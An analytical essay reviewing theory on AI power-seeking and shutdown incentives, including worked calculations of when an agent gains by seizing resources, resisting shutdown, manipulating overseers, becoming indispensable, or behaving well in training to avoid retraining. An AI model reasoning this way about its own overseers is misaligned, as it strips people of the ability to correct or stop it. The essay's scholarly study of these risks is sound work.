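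An agent that cares about a region may still ruin it for the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into an X, to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If a region contains 0110, the agent burns the first 0 and uses the energy to change the last one, which leaves X111 and raises its score from 2 to 3. If the residents liked the original pattern, they have lost it.

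Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and acknowledge that their model makes large simplifications. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real system could do in a complicated world. It is also not part of the universe it acts on, so the model handles damage to the agent awkwardly.

### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) finds little in these results to worry about. Thorstad argues that people already knew an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly, whereas the power-seeking argument is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including those that do care about people.

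The result about agents that care slightly does cover some of those, but it establishes only that the agent takes something from the region, which might be one unused field or the whole biosphere. Governments routinely move resources between regions, often for good reasons. Predicting catastrophe also requires showing that the agent is likely to find an option that would permanently disempower humanity, and to judge it better to take that option than not to. Thorstad argues that the model gives no reason to expect this.

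He also points out that the agent's designers presumably choose how much each region of the toy universe counts. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. This would protect the region from theft, but the agent would still replace 0110 with as many 1s as it could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect something similar in reality because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies, correctly, that this is a separate claim which their theorems do not support. The disagreement then depends on whether designers can make an agent value what people value, which the model cannot settle because it simply assigns the agent its values.

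Thorstad suggests a simple repair in which the agent could estimate the probability, γ, that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by γ². Suppose seizing a region is worth 1,000 points and has a γ of 0.1, while a harmless alternative is worth 50 and has a γ of 0.99. The adjusted values are 10 and about 49, so the agent chooses the harmless action. If the seizure were worth 10,000 points, however, its adjusted value would be 100 and the agent would choose it. Thorstad's other version avoids this problem by ruling out any action with a γ below some threshold. Both versions require the agent to estimate γ honestly and accurately, even when a high estimate would let it do what it otherwise prefers.

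His remaining complaint is that the agent in the model is very clever but has very crude values. It can outmanoeuvre humanity, yet its preferences amount to counting 1s, and it cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons. Someone who expects real systems to have richer values can accept every theorem and remain unworried. The theorems are still useful against the view that an agent that cares nothing for people would leave them alone.

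### When taking beats buying

An agent that doesn't care about people might still prefer to trade with them. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall and Waser argued that powerful AI systems would cooperate because trade and collaboration are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro lists trade first among the ways an agent might get resources from others, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. The agent's choice depends on what it would have to give up to use each method.

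Suppose an agent can buy a resource worth 100 for 40, a gain of 60. It could instead try to seize the resource, gaining the full 100 if it succeeds and losing 50 if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain from seizure is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. This exceeds 60 only when p is above 110/150, or about 73 per cent. At even odds, the expected gain from seizure is only 25, so a purely selfish agent would buy the resource.

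Greater capability can change each of these numbers. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, and at a 95 per cent chance of success its expected gain from seizure is 92.5. It may also lose less if it fails. If it lost only 20, it would prefer seizure at any chance of success above about 67 per cent. But a more capable agent may also negotiate better. With the original loss from failure, lowering the price to 20 would raise the threshold to about 87 per cent. Greater capability therefore doesn't always make seizure more attractive. But once seizure is nearly certain to succeed, the agent would prefer it even to a good bargain, because buying would still require it to pay something.

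Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in general terms. In their model, the agent trades as long as trading gains it more resources than force or other means would. They accept that this could make cooperation the best policy for a machine that is not much more powerful than all of humanity. Whether any system could overpower humanity is a separate question.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

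The economic theory of *comparative advantage* explains why the strong may gain from trading with the weak. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both. But in the time one repair takes, the AI could make 5 designs, while the person could make only half a design. If the AI gives the person 1 design for each repair, each trade leaves the AI 4 designs better off and the person half a design better off.

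*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues on these grounds that people could remain useful to AI systems long after the systems surpassed them at every valuable task. The systems' time might become so valuable that they would prefer to leave less valuable work to people.

The theory compares trade with no trade and assumes that neither side can take what the other owns. It also doesn't determine the person's share of the gains. Any price between half a design and 5 designs per repair benefits both sides, but a price near the bottom of that range might not pay for the person's food. If supervising the person cost the AI more than 4.5 designs per repair, no price would benefit both.

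A more serious problem arises if the AI can use the resources that keep the person alive. Suppose the person's land and energy could run another copy of the AI, which would do 20 repairs an hour where the person does 2. Trading with the person is still better for the AI than ignoring them, but replacing them could be better than either. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to hire people who exist and own things, but not to let them keep what they own.

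### Law and repeated dealing

Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath and notes that laws and enforcement usually stop such people from causing harm. He recommends a similar legal structure for AI, together with cooperative goals. In the example of the resource worth 100, increasing the penalty for a failed seizure from 50 to 1,000 would raise the chance of success needed to justify an attempt from 73 to about 96 per cent.

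The law also affects how much an agent can expect from trade. If the agent cannot enforce a contract, the seller may take its money and deliver nothing. If this happens half the time, the expected gain from buying falls from 60 to 10. Seizure then becomes the better choice at any chance of success above 40 per cent, which makes the agent more dangerous even though its capabilities have not changed.

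Salib and Goldstein believe that present law puts people and AI systems in this kind of position. An AI cannot own property or sue, and the company that made it owns it and may switch it off or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacks by people include shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by the AI means preventing people from pursuing their goals. Each cell gives the payoff to people first, then the payoff to the AI.

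| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and receive 1,000, although both would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard problem in game theory.

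Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would do little good, because it already expects to be switched off. A treaty against attacks would not help either, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing time for a cure for a disease. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future bargains. A court could also penalise an AI that owned property by taking some of it away.

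Under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner if peaceful trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff of 3,000. Peace would still not be certain, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack than to do nothing. Each side would therefore need some confidence that the other would remain peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they chose. Their model also treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another.

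Repeated trade also protects people only if the agent cannot seize the source of what they sell. Suppose the agent could buy the resource worth 100 every year for ten years, for a total gain of 600. If a successful theft brought it one year's supply and ended the trade, it would have no reason to steal before the final year, because even two more purchases would gain it 120, which is more than the 100 it could steal. But if it could seize the mine, success would be worth 1,000. If failure would still lose it 50, it would prefer seizure at any chance of success above about 62 per cent, which is lower than the threshold for a single purchase. People are therefore safer selling work that requires their continued cooperation than selling ore that the agent could extract without them.

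Property rights would also let an agent reinvest what it earned. It might trade peacefully for years and become powerful enough to stop trading peacefully. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AI systems would use their contracts to gain power, but they expect the rights to reduce the danger on balance. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human ability, within wide limits. They accept that a much more powerful system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so neither the prospect of future trade nor the threat of a lawsuit would restrain it.

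## Why a system may have reason to prevent human interference

An agent can use the resources it gathers only while it keeps running. Anyone who can switch it off can therefore stop it from reaching its goal, which gives the agent a reason to care about who controls the switch and how likely they are to use it.

### Fetching the coffee

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to bring someone a cup of coffee has no fear of death and places no value on its own existence. But if somebody switches it off on the way, the coffee never arrives, so plans that keep the robot running score higher than plans that don't. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

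*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to the robot only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas a system with broader goals would have reason to survive for much longer.

### A ten-year job with a risk of shutdown

Suppose the company agent earns 1 unit of profit a year for ten years, but at the start of each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the board shuts it down for good. The chance that it is still running is 90 per cent in the first year, 81 per cent in the second and about 35 per cent in the tenth. Its expected total is 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9 units. With no risk of shutdown it would earn 10, so removing the risk is worth up to 4.1 units to it.

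The length of the job makes a large difference:

| Length of job | Total with no shutdown risk | Expected total at 10% a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 years | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 30 years | 30 | 8.6 | 21.4 |

Resistance can also leave the agent worse off. The agent could expect 5.9 units from doing nothing, so if a failed attempt to disable the switch led to immediate shutdown, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 59 per cent. If the yearly risk of shutdown were only 1 per cent, the agent could expect about 9.5 units from doing nothing, and the threshold would rise to about 95 per cent. So an agent that people rarely want to switch off has little to gain from resisting them.

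A successor can remove the agent's incentive to prevent interference. If the board replaced the agent with an identical one that carried on at once, expected profit would still be 10 units. If the replacement earned only 0.8 units a year, the expected loss would be about 0.8 units instead of 4.1. Bostrom notes that software agents could easily make exact copies of themselves, so preserving any particular copy need not matter much to them. But a successor with a different goal might earn no profit, in which case the expected loss would again be 4.1 units.

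Real agents may also have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with the whole set. Suppose the company agent also cared about obeying the board, and counted defiance as a loss of 5 units. It would then accept the risk of shutdown, because defiance would gain it only 4.1. Predicting what an agent is likely to do therefore requires knowing its other goals and how much they matter to it, as well as the profit calculation.

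Thorstad objects instead to the role shutdown plays in the larger argument. If a system were already pursuing a catastrophic goal, its reason to avoid shutdown would help explain why people might fail to stop it, but wouldn't show why it would have such a goal. An agent might value keeping its options open, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to protect them.

Thorstad is right that the incentive may be weak, but how much a weak incentive matters depends on what weighs against it. Although the agent would give up at most 4.1 units of profit to avoid shutdown, that figure doesn't limit the harm it might do to other people if its objective leaves that harm out.

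### Other kinds of interference

People can interfere with an agent without switching it off. If the board instead halved the agent's budget, and this halved its profits, the expected loss in the ten-year example would be about 2.1 units rather than 4.1.

Changing the agent's goal could be worse for profit than shutting it down. Suppose the board redirected the agent to cleaning the river, which cost the company half a unit a year. The company would lose the profit the agent would have made and also pay for the cleaning, so the expected loss would be about 6.2 units. The agent would still be running, but this would not help achieve its original goal.

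Inspection affects the agent indirectly, by changing the chance of other interference. If an inspection uncovered something that raised the yearly risk of shutdown from 10 to 20 per cent, expected profit would fall from 5.9 units to 3.6. If it reassured the board and cut the risk to 5 per cent, expected profit would rise to 7.6. An agent with nothing to hide could therefore have a reason to welcome inspection.

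### Four ways to respond

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how an agent might respond to people's power to override it, which Clark calls their veto. Clark revised the paper through 45 rounds of criticism from AI models, but says this is no substitute for peer review.

The agent can comply and accept the risk of interference, or make itself indispensable so that people become reluctant to stop it. It can also try to persuade or influence them, or resist by disabling the people who hold the veto or their means of using it. Clark compares each response with compliance. The gain is the chance of success multiplied by the loss that success would recover. Clark then subtracts what the agent gives up by trying, and also subtracts the chance of provoking people to intervene multiplied by how much worse that would be than compliance.

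These numbers are invented for the ten-year example. Provoking the board leads to immediate shutdown, leaving the agent 5.9 units worse off than if it had complied. If the agent resists successfully, it avoids the whole 4.1-unit loss but loses 2 units' worth of human help, such as repairs, so it recovers only 2.1 units.

| Response | Chance of success | Loss recovered | Cost of trying | Chance of provoking shutdown | Net gain |
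|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Becoming indispensable | 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Persuasion | 50% | 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Resistance | 30% | 2.1 | 0 | 70% | −3.5 |

Given these numbers, the agent would make itself indispensable. If losing human help left it 5 units worse off, resistance would be worse than compliance even if resistance had no other downside and were certain to succeed.

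Clark argues that employees, firms and government contractors face the same kind of choice. They almost never overthrow the people they answer to, but often make themselves hard to replace, lobby, or withhold useful information. The comparison suggests that quiet influence is a more likely problem than open revolt, at least while an agent depends on people and could easily fail.

That could change over time. An agent might use persuasion to weaken supervision and gradually learn to do without human help. If its chance of resisting successfully rose to 95 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of provoking shutdown, and it no longer had any human help to lose, resistance would gain it about 3.6 units and become its best choice. Clark acknowledges that comparing the options at a single moment cannot represent this strategy of weakening supervision first.

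### When the goal is human welfare

Clark argues that many goals of promoting human welfare would give an agent no reason to preserve people's power to overrule it. Clark agrees that an agent that truly aimed at human welfare, rather than profit, would not destroy humanity, since there would be no welfare left to promote. But people can be well fed, healthy and content without being in charge, so the agent could leave everyone comfortable while making sure that their power to overrule it never had any effect.

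An agent might prevent human interference as a form of paternalism, because the people who oversee it differ from those whose welfare it promotes. Overseers may intervene for reasons that have little to do with welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure. The agent might therefore judge that preventing those interventions could make people better off.

Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of a million equally well-off people, and 50 officials can overrule it. It calculates that manipulating the officials would prevent enough mistaken interventions to raise total welfare by 1 per cent. Even if the manipulation destroyed all the officials' welfare, total welfare would fall by only 0.005 per cent, so the agent has reason to manipulate them. If 20,000 people shared the power to overrule it, destroying all their welfare would reduce the total by 2 per cent. That loss would exceed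 the 1 per cent gain, so the agent would have reason to leave them alone.

Clark applies the same reasoning to the whole world. Nobody keeps a register of people who can overrule AI systems, so Clark makes a rough assumption that AI companies and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If manipulating all these overseers gained the agent even a thousandth of what its goal could achieve, then under Clark's assumptions the harm to them could outweigh the gain only if there were about 8 million or more of them.

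The argument assumes that the agent adds up welfare person by person and that manipulation harms only the officials. Changing these assumptions can reverse the result. If living under officials with no real control made each of the million people 2 per cent worse off, manipulation would do more harm than good. The result would also reverse if the goal gave enough extra weight to the worst-off, or if it forbade the agent to violate people's informed control. The argument also fails if the agent would lose more than it gained by influencing the officials.

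Clark's most important condition is that the agent sees no value in correction, because it believes that overseers can neither teach it anything about its goal nor catch mistakes it would otherwise make. If the agent in the example thought that the officials would catch errors that would reduce total welfare by more than 1 per cent, it would have reason to keep them alert and well informed. Some proposals for safer AI rely on this kind of uncertainty. Clark conjectures that agents will normally be settled in their goals and confident in their own competence, but concedes that the present evidence suggests otherwise.

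Overseers may also intervene less because they know what the agent is doing and have rightly come to trust it. In that case their veto still works, and they choose not to use it. But if they intervene less because the agent has misled them or limited their options, they have lost control even though the veto still exists. An outsider who saw only that the overseers never used their veto could not tell which had happened.

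Clark also tested whether AI models could work out the basic incentive for themselves. In the main experiment, eight models from different developers each received the premises ten times, with no story and none of the paper's vocabulary. Six of them usually concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective, whatever its goal. A single AI model scored the answers, knowing which model had written each one. Under the premises, the models had to treat human intervention as having no corrective value, so the result shows that they could follow the argument but not what they would do if someone tried to switch them off.

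### Why an agent might protect its goal

An agent can survive but lose its final goal. Bostrom argues that it has a reason to prevent this, because it is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later. This reason applies only to final goals, not to sub-goals such as buying warehouses.

Suppose that after three years the board proposes to retrain the agent to maximise orders instead of profit. The retrained agent would earn 0.4 units of profit a year instead of 1, a loss of 4.2 units over the remaining seven years. If the agent judges the proposal by profit, it has a reason to avoid retraining, however good it would become at winning orders. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how a system that plans far enough ahead might behave as its trainers want in order to avoid modification, then pursue its own goal once training ends.

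Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software, because a copy with the same goal can carry on the work. He also gives reasons why an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

- Other agents may refuse to deal with it unless it can prove that it will keep its promises. It could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them check.
- Others may care what its goals are, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them by changing.
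- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is worth. If remembering what to do in some remote situation cost 0.01 units, and had a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 units, the agent would do better to forget it.

The standard argument also depends on how an agent judges the future. Clark cites a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, which found that an agent that judges future outcomes by its present goals is not harmed by being able to change those goals. An agent that judged each outcome by the goals it would have at the time might replace a difficult goal with one that was easy to satisfy. An agent that ignored the effects of changing its goals might let them change through indifference.

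### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, choosing suitable ways to achieve an end, from *ends-rationality*, having good reasons for the end itself. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They claim that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because there is no moment at which it has the goal and fails to take the means rationality requires.

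One of their examples, as a critic retells it, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She did what her goal required while she had it, and she doesn't fail at it by stopping because she no longer has it.

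The critic in the LessWrong discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it, so keeping the goal is a means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that it is normally means-irrational to throw away something you will need for a goal, but not when that thing is the goal itself, because by the time the failure comes, the agent no longer wants what it has failed to achieve.

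The critic seems to have the stronger argument. Means-rationality concerns what an agent does now about the goals it has now, and Marian can see on the first day that leaving the button alone will leave the wall unfinished. Southan and colleagues need a reason to treat losing the goal differently from losing the paintbrush. Her not minding later doesn't seem to be enough, because on the first day she wanted a blue wall, whether or not she would later mind not having one.

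Other participants thought the objection applied only to very short-sighted agents. Suppose the company agent can choose between two actions that each earn 1 unit this year, but one of them also changes its goal so that it earns nothing afterwards. An agent that counted only this year's profit would be indifferent, but one that counted all ten years would see that changing its goal would lose it 9 units. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant, because the paper is about what rationality requires and does not predict what an agent will do. Southan also accepted that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

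Most of the practical worry remains despite that concession, because an agent built to maximise ten-year profit, and to judge every action by its present goal, would avoid losing that goal even if no rule of rationality required it to. One participant suggested that AI systems may well turn out like this, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it depends on a superintelligence not being completely alien, whereas Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover minds unlike any we know. A board therefore could not tell from its agent's intelligence alone whether the agent would resist retraining, and would have to find out how it judges its own future.

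## Do most possible goals favour seeking power?

The company agent has a reason to avoid shutdown because it wants ten years of profit. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers agents with a much wider range of goals. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most possible goals would give an agent similar reasons to keep itself running and gain power. Their results depend on which goals they count as possible and how likely they assume each one is.

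### One way to stop and many ways to continue

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among n other outcomes. Nobody knows its goal, so we give each outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so shutdown is the favourite with probability 1/(n + 1). The probability that the agent does best to keep running is therefore n/(n + 1), which is about 67 per cent with two outcomes besides shutdown, 90 per cent with nine, and 99 per cent with 99.

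This agent has no instinct for survival. Compared with any single alternative, shutdown is better for half of the possible goals. It is usually not the best option overall because it would have to be better than every alternative.

The 90 per cent figure depends on the nine values being independent. If the agent cared only about something all nine outcomes shared, such as a clean river, it would value them equally, and shutdown would be its favourite half the time. The figure also depends on how finely someone divides the future into outcomes. Listing a separate outcome for every colour the agent might paint the office would increase n, but an agent that didn't care about paint would have no more reason to keep running.

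### A formula for power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, each with its own reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is, possibly with some randomness. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A *policy* gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

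They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of an agent in state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a kind of average reward per step, which stays finite however far ahead the agent looks.

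Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that can stay in its present state but can only make brief visits to the other has a power between these, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

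For most goals to favour seeking power, the agent must also value later rewards. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward, so it is no more likely to choose a state that leads to many options than one that leads to few.

### What "most" counts

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on which reward functions someone considers likely. If the agent were certain to be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. To deal with this in their theorems, they take a distribution of reward functions and compare all the versions of it produced by shuffling the rewards among the states.

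For example, an agent can end up shut down, in Paris or in Rome, and it gives these outcomes the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and one of the cities has it in the other four, so most orders favour staying on. But an agent that values shutdown most will shut down.

The theorems also need a way to compare options when two positions lead to different places. Turner and colleagues describe an option by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the agent can enter a large room or a small one. The symmetry condition is that the large room contains a *copy* of the small room's options, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the small room into an option in the large one.

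Thorstad simplifies the two main theorems. If the large room contains a copy of the small room's options, then for any discount rate the agent has at least as much power in the large room as in the small one under most versions of the rewards. If it is also true that no other action leads to either room, entering the large room is at least as likely to be optimal as entering the small one under most versions. "Most" here means that at least as many versions favour the large room as favour the small one. The share can reach 90 or 99 per cent in particular cases, but the definition doesn't require it.

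An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down. A room in which the agent can settle usually contains a copy of that option and others too, which is why, under the theorems, most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

A more powerful position can be a detour from an agent's goals, so it isn't true by definition that power helps an agent reach them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal. The same can happen on a railway journey where a traveller is equally likely to prefer any of three cities. The central station has trains to all three, but a local line reaches two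 of them sooner. The central station keeps more options open, yet two-thirds of travellers should take the local line. The theorem's conditions exclude cases like these.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real AI system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. But Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that even decision-makers that aren't optimal tend to seek power if they are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, and applied their results to what an agent might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

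This broadens the result but makes it less alarming. A system that picked at random from ten outcomes, one of which was shutdown, would avoid shutdown nine times out of ten, but it would give up nothing to do so and would not fight anyone who tried to turn it off. We therefore can't infer how strongly an agent would resist shutdown from a high probability that it avoids it.

Training may not remove the tendency to seek power, even though developers do not choose goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and prove, under some further simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

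A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training teaches an agent to value shutdown at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent encounters n new outcomes, each equally likely to have any value on the scale. It avoids shutdown if at least one of them is worth more than 0.9. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 per cent for two new outcomes and about 88 per cent for 20. Teaching the agent to value shutdown highly is therefore less likely to work as the number of alternatives grows, unless training gives shutdown the highest possible value.

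But the calculation assumes that training doesn't affect how the agent values things it hasn't seen. A child who learns not to steal from one shop usually applies the lesson to other shops. If AI systems generalise in a similar way, they are very unlikely to learn many of the goals that fit the training rewards. Other goals remain plausible, such as pursuing orders when orders and profit rose together in training.

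### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that seems most favourable to Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He calls the agent Sia and asks what anyone could predict about her choices. Sia gives a value to each complete way the world might turn out, including her own actions. Gallow assumes that every such world has the same expected value, that values above and below it are equally likely, and that knowing the value of one world doesn't help predict the value of another.

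Gallow also distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue it, which Bostrom's definition combines. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

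When Sia compares two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, no matter how we describe them. In the earlier example, shutdown likewise had an even chance against any single alternative. We can make predictions only when she has more than two options, and in those cases Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. A sure outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). In his example with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves the least to chance with a probability of about 38 per cent, the next with about 33 per cent, and the one that leaves the most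 to chance with about 29 per cent.

She is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take the one prize on offer today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. Today's prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose tea or coffee, and changing her desires now would make her choose tea. She can have tea with her old desires, coffee with her old desires, or tea with her new ones. If the values of these three outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, changing her desires is best only one time in three. Gallow claims only that in some decisions she will keep her desires more than half the time.

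Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. Becoming cleverer or developing a new technology may make the future harder to predict, which would count against doing either. A preference for having further choices does not always favour survival either. In Gallow's example, the agent Sia can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play.

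He doubts that these biases make human extinction likely. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also create choices for her by forcing her to make decisions. He adds that an outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

Less comfortingly, Gallow also shows that when Sia chooses among n acts, the probability that she picks any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she had three options and one was to overthrow humanity, she would choose it at least a quarter of the time. With 11 options, this minimum falls below one in a thousand, although the true probability could be much higher.

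### When similar worlds have similar values

The assumption that Sia values each world independently implies, strangely, that loving a world with a million trees makes her no more likely to like an otherwise identical world with one more tree. When Gallow posted a draft online, one commenter objected that the values of worlds with shared features should not be independent.

Another commenter complained that Gallow's models didn't include actions like those on Bostrom's list, and suggested a model that did. In this model, 1,000 numbers describe the world, and an agent acts for a million steps. Its goal is chosen at random, using a method that usually gives similar worlds similar values. The agent can change the numbers a little at a time, or first gather resources and develop technology that let it change them more. The commenter expected most such agents to gather resources early, but did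 not prove it.

Gallow replied that two of the biases he had described would conflict. More plans would begin by gathering resources, because resources create further choices, but those plans would also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

The critics seem right that full independence removes much of what makes resources useful. Money helps someone who wants trees because they usually want more trees, whatever else happens. But similarity can also weaken an agent's reason to avoid shutdown, as it did for the agent that cared only about a clean river. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing which features of the world its goals depend on, and counting possible worlds won't reveal this.

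### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney does not assume independence. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goal, he assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, that every pattern of values is possible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. His model is also more general than earlier models such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe of separate regions, because it covers any finite sequence of choices and chance events.

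Tarsney measures power by the *lotteries* an agent can bring about. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He compares two positions in four ways:

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | How an agent with a random goal chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and more | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Interiority | Room to improve on the weaker position in every direction | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
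| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose the stronger position |

Survival is roughly a case of inclusion, because an agent that survives could do nothing, which would affect the world much as its destruction would, or it could do something else. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Some agents will have no use for the extra options, so inclusion makes an agent more likely, but not certain, to choose the position with more options.

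Money and computing power can come closer to interiority. Suppose an agent can set the probability of each of three outcomes anywhere between 30 and 40 per cent, as long as they add up to 100. With more computers, it could set each between 10 and 80 per cent. Whichever outcome it likes best, the extra computers would let it make that outcome more likely, so it would accept at least a small risk to get them.

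Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the predictions. Suppose one position gives a 1/2 chance of a red prize, a 1/3 chance of a blue one and a 1/6 chance of a green one. Another position offers a choice of two lotteries. One swaps the chances of red and blue, and the other gives red a 1/6 chance, blue 2/3 and green 1/6. The second position has more power in the sense of permuted inclusion, but only the half of agents that prefer blue to red will choose it, because the additional lottery doesn't help agents that prefer red.

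Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely fit these definitions exactly, because most actions close off some possibilities as they open others. For example, if the company agent seized its suppliers' factories, it might gain machinery but lose any chance of dealing with suppliers who trust it.

### Easy and hard to please

Ranking every position by its power on a single scale would make it easier to predict what agents will do. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can work for agents whose goals are completely unknown. In one version of his example, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it eliminate one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent and leaves each of the others at about 8 per cent.

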